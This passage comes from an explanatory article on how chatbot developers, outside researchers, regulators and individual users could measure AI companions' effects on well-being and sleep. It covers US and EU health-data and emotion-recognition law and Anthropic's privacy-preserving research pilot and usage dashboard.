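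*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed more bills to protect children in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions. One bill from that year's session, as amended in June, would have combined evaluation with surveillance. According to *SB 1119* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), it would have required operators to assess risks to children using data from actual use and to undergo yearly audits. The state's attorney general would have had to set up a way for researchers to see anonymised, aggregated audit data. Operators would also have had to notify parents within 12 hours if a child's linked account showed a substantial risk of harm. The assessments and audits could help to evaluate a system, but the alerts would expose families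 to the problems of false alarms.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general duty to assess well-being. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. The duty applies only to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million in 2025, so it could be designated, but a companion app with two million users could not. The Act doesn't specify a method, so a company could meet this duty without measuring users' sleep.

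The limits on collecting data are stricter. EU data protection law gives special protection to health data, and the EU's top court ruled in 2022 that sensitive facts a company can deduce from other data get the same protection. A developer that inferred depression from Joan's late messages would therefore probably be handling health data, even if she had never mentioned her health. It would usually need her explicit consent or a specific legal exception, such as one for scientific research. A 2025 ruling, described in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), also requires the company that collects the data to tell people about it.

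These rules don't apply to properly anonymous statistics, but the standard for anonymity is demanding. The EU's draft guidelines require that nobody be able to single out a person, match her to other data or draw a specific conclusion about her.

The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and requires companies that use it elsewhere to tell the people it is used on. But its definition covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm, and the Commission's guidelines exclude the analysis of written text. Software that infers sadness from a user's voice would count as emotion recognition, but software that infers it from the typed message "I've been crying all night" would not, even though the message reveals more.

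In the United States, Washington State's My Health My Data Act is one of the strictest limits on such measurement. It has applied to most companies since March 2024 and covers health information that a company infers from other data, including with machine learning. A company needs consent to collect this information unless the information is necessary for something the user has requested, and users can sue. Anthropic says its policy for states with such laws concerns people who connect health apps to Claude. But under Washington's definition, an estimate of someone's insomnia based on when she sends messages could count as health data even if she hasn't connected an app.

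A developer could meet all these limits with a panel of consenting adults. The limits mainly rule out the cheaper alternative of inferring every user's condition from the logs without asking.

### Who else could do the measuring

Others have better reasons to publish bad news but less access to the evidence. The table compares what each could do at present.

| Who measures | Assign versions at random | Follow the same people for months |
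|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes, with their consent |
| Outside researchers with aggregate access | Only if the developer does it for them | Not in Anthropic's pilot |
| Regulators | Only by making a developer do it | Only by making a developer do it |
| Individual users | No, but they can vary their own habits | Only themselves |

Anthropic tried the second arrangement in spring 2026 with researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the questions, and the researchers received only categories and counts. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but says it could not block findings for being inconvenient. The Oxford group found that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer, though, as with Joan's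 late nights, this does not show which caused which.

Outside researchers had trouble checking the categories because they could not read the chats. They tested their questions on a public collection of conversations, but some that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing is wrong. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions.

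Specialists at Imperial College London tested the pilot's privacy protections by trying for two weeks to identify users from the results, and failed. But each study used a separate random sample, so researchers could not follow a person from September to November, and Anthropic would have to reconsider the privacy risks before allowing that. The pilot was also slow and expensive, and Anthropic chose the partners and paid for the analysis.

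One way to follow people over time is to recruit volunteers. Anthropic says it already tells people who take part in its interviews that it may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude. If outside researchers ran such a study and added sleep data, they would have most of what a panel study needs, but they would still need the developer to assign each participant a version of the AI system.

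Regulators could order it to do so, but they would first have to know what to ask for. Even members of OpenAI's council on well-being do not know how the company estimated the number of users who show signs of psychosis or mania, according to the Pulitzer Center's story. A regulator with the power to inspect the method could at least find out how often the classifier is wrong.

Users can also look at their own data. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a dashboard, launched in beta in July, that shows people when and for what they have used Claude over periods of up to a year. They can set quiet hours or break reminders, and dismiss either. Anthropic says it does not use the information for anything else. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) compares the questions about healthy use to those raised by social media, but describes the data involved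 as "even more intimate".

Joan knows things that no developer does, such as that her partner left in October. She could also run an experiment on herself by tossing a coin each evening to decide whether to stop chatting at 11 pm, then comparing her sleep on the two kinds of night. If her sleep varies by 45 minutes from night to night and late chats shorten it by an hour, she would need about 18 nights to have a good chance of detecting the difference, according to the usual formula. If they shorten it by only 20 minutes, she would need more than five months. She would have to get the sleep data from her watch, because the dashboard does not show sleep and leaves out any conversation connected to a health tool.

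Joan would learn more about her own late chats from this than from any average, as long as one night's chat didn't affect the next night's sleep. It wouldn't help Anthropic decide which version to release, and it would be little help to someone like Jim, who was in no state to run an experiment by the time he stopped sleeping.
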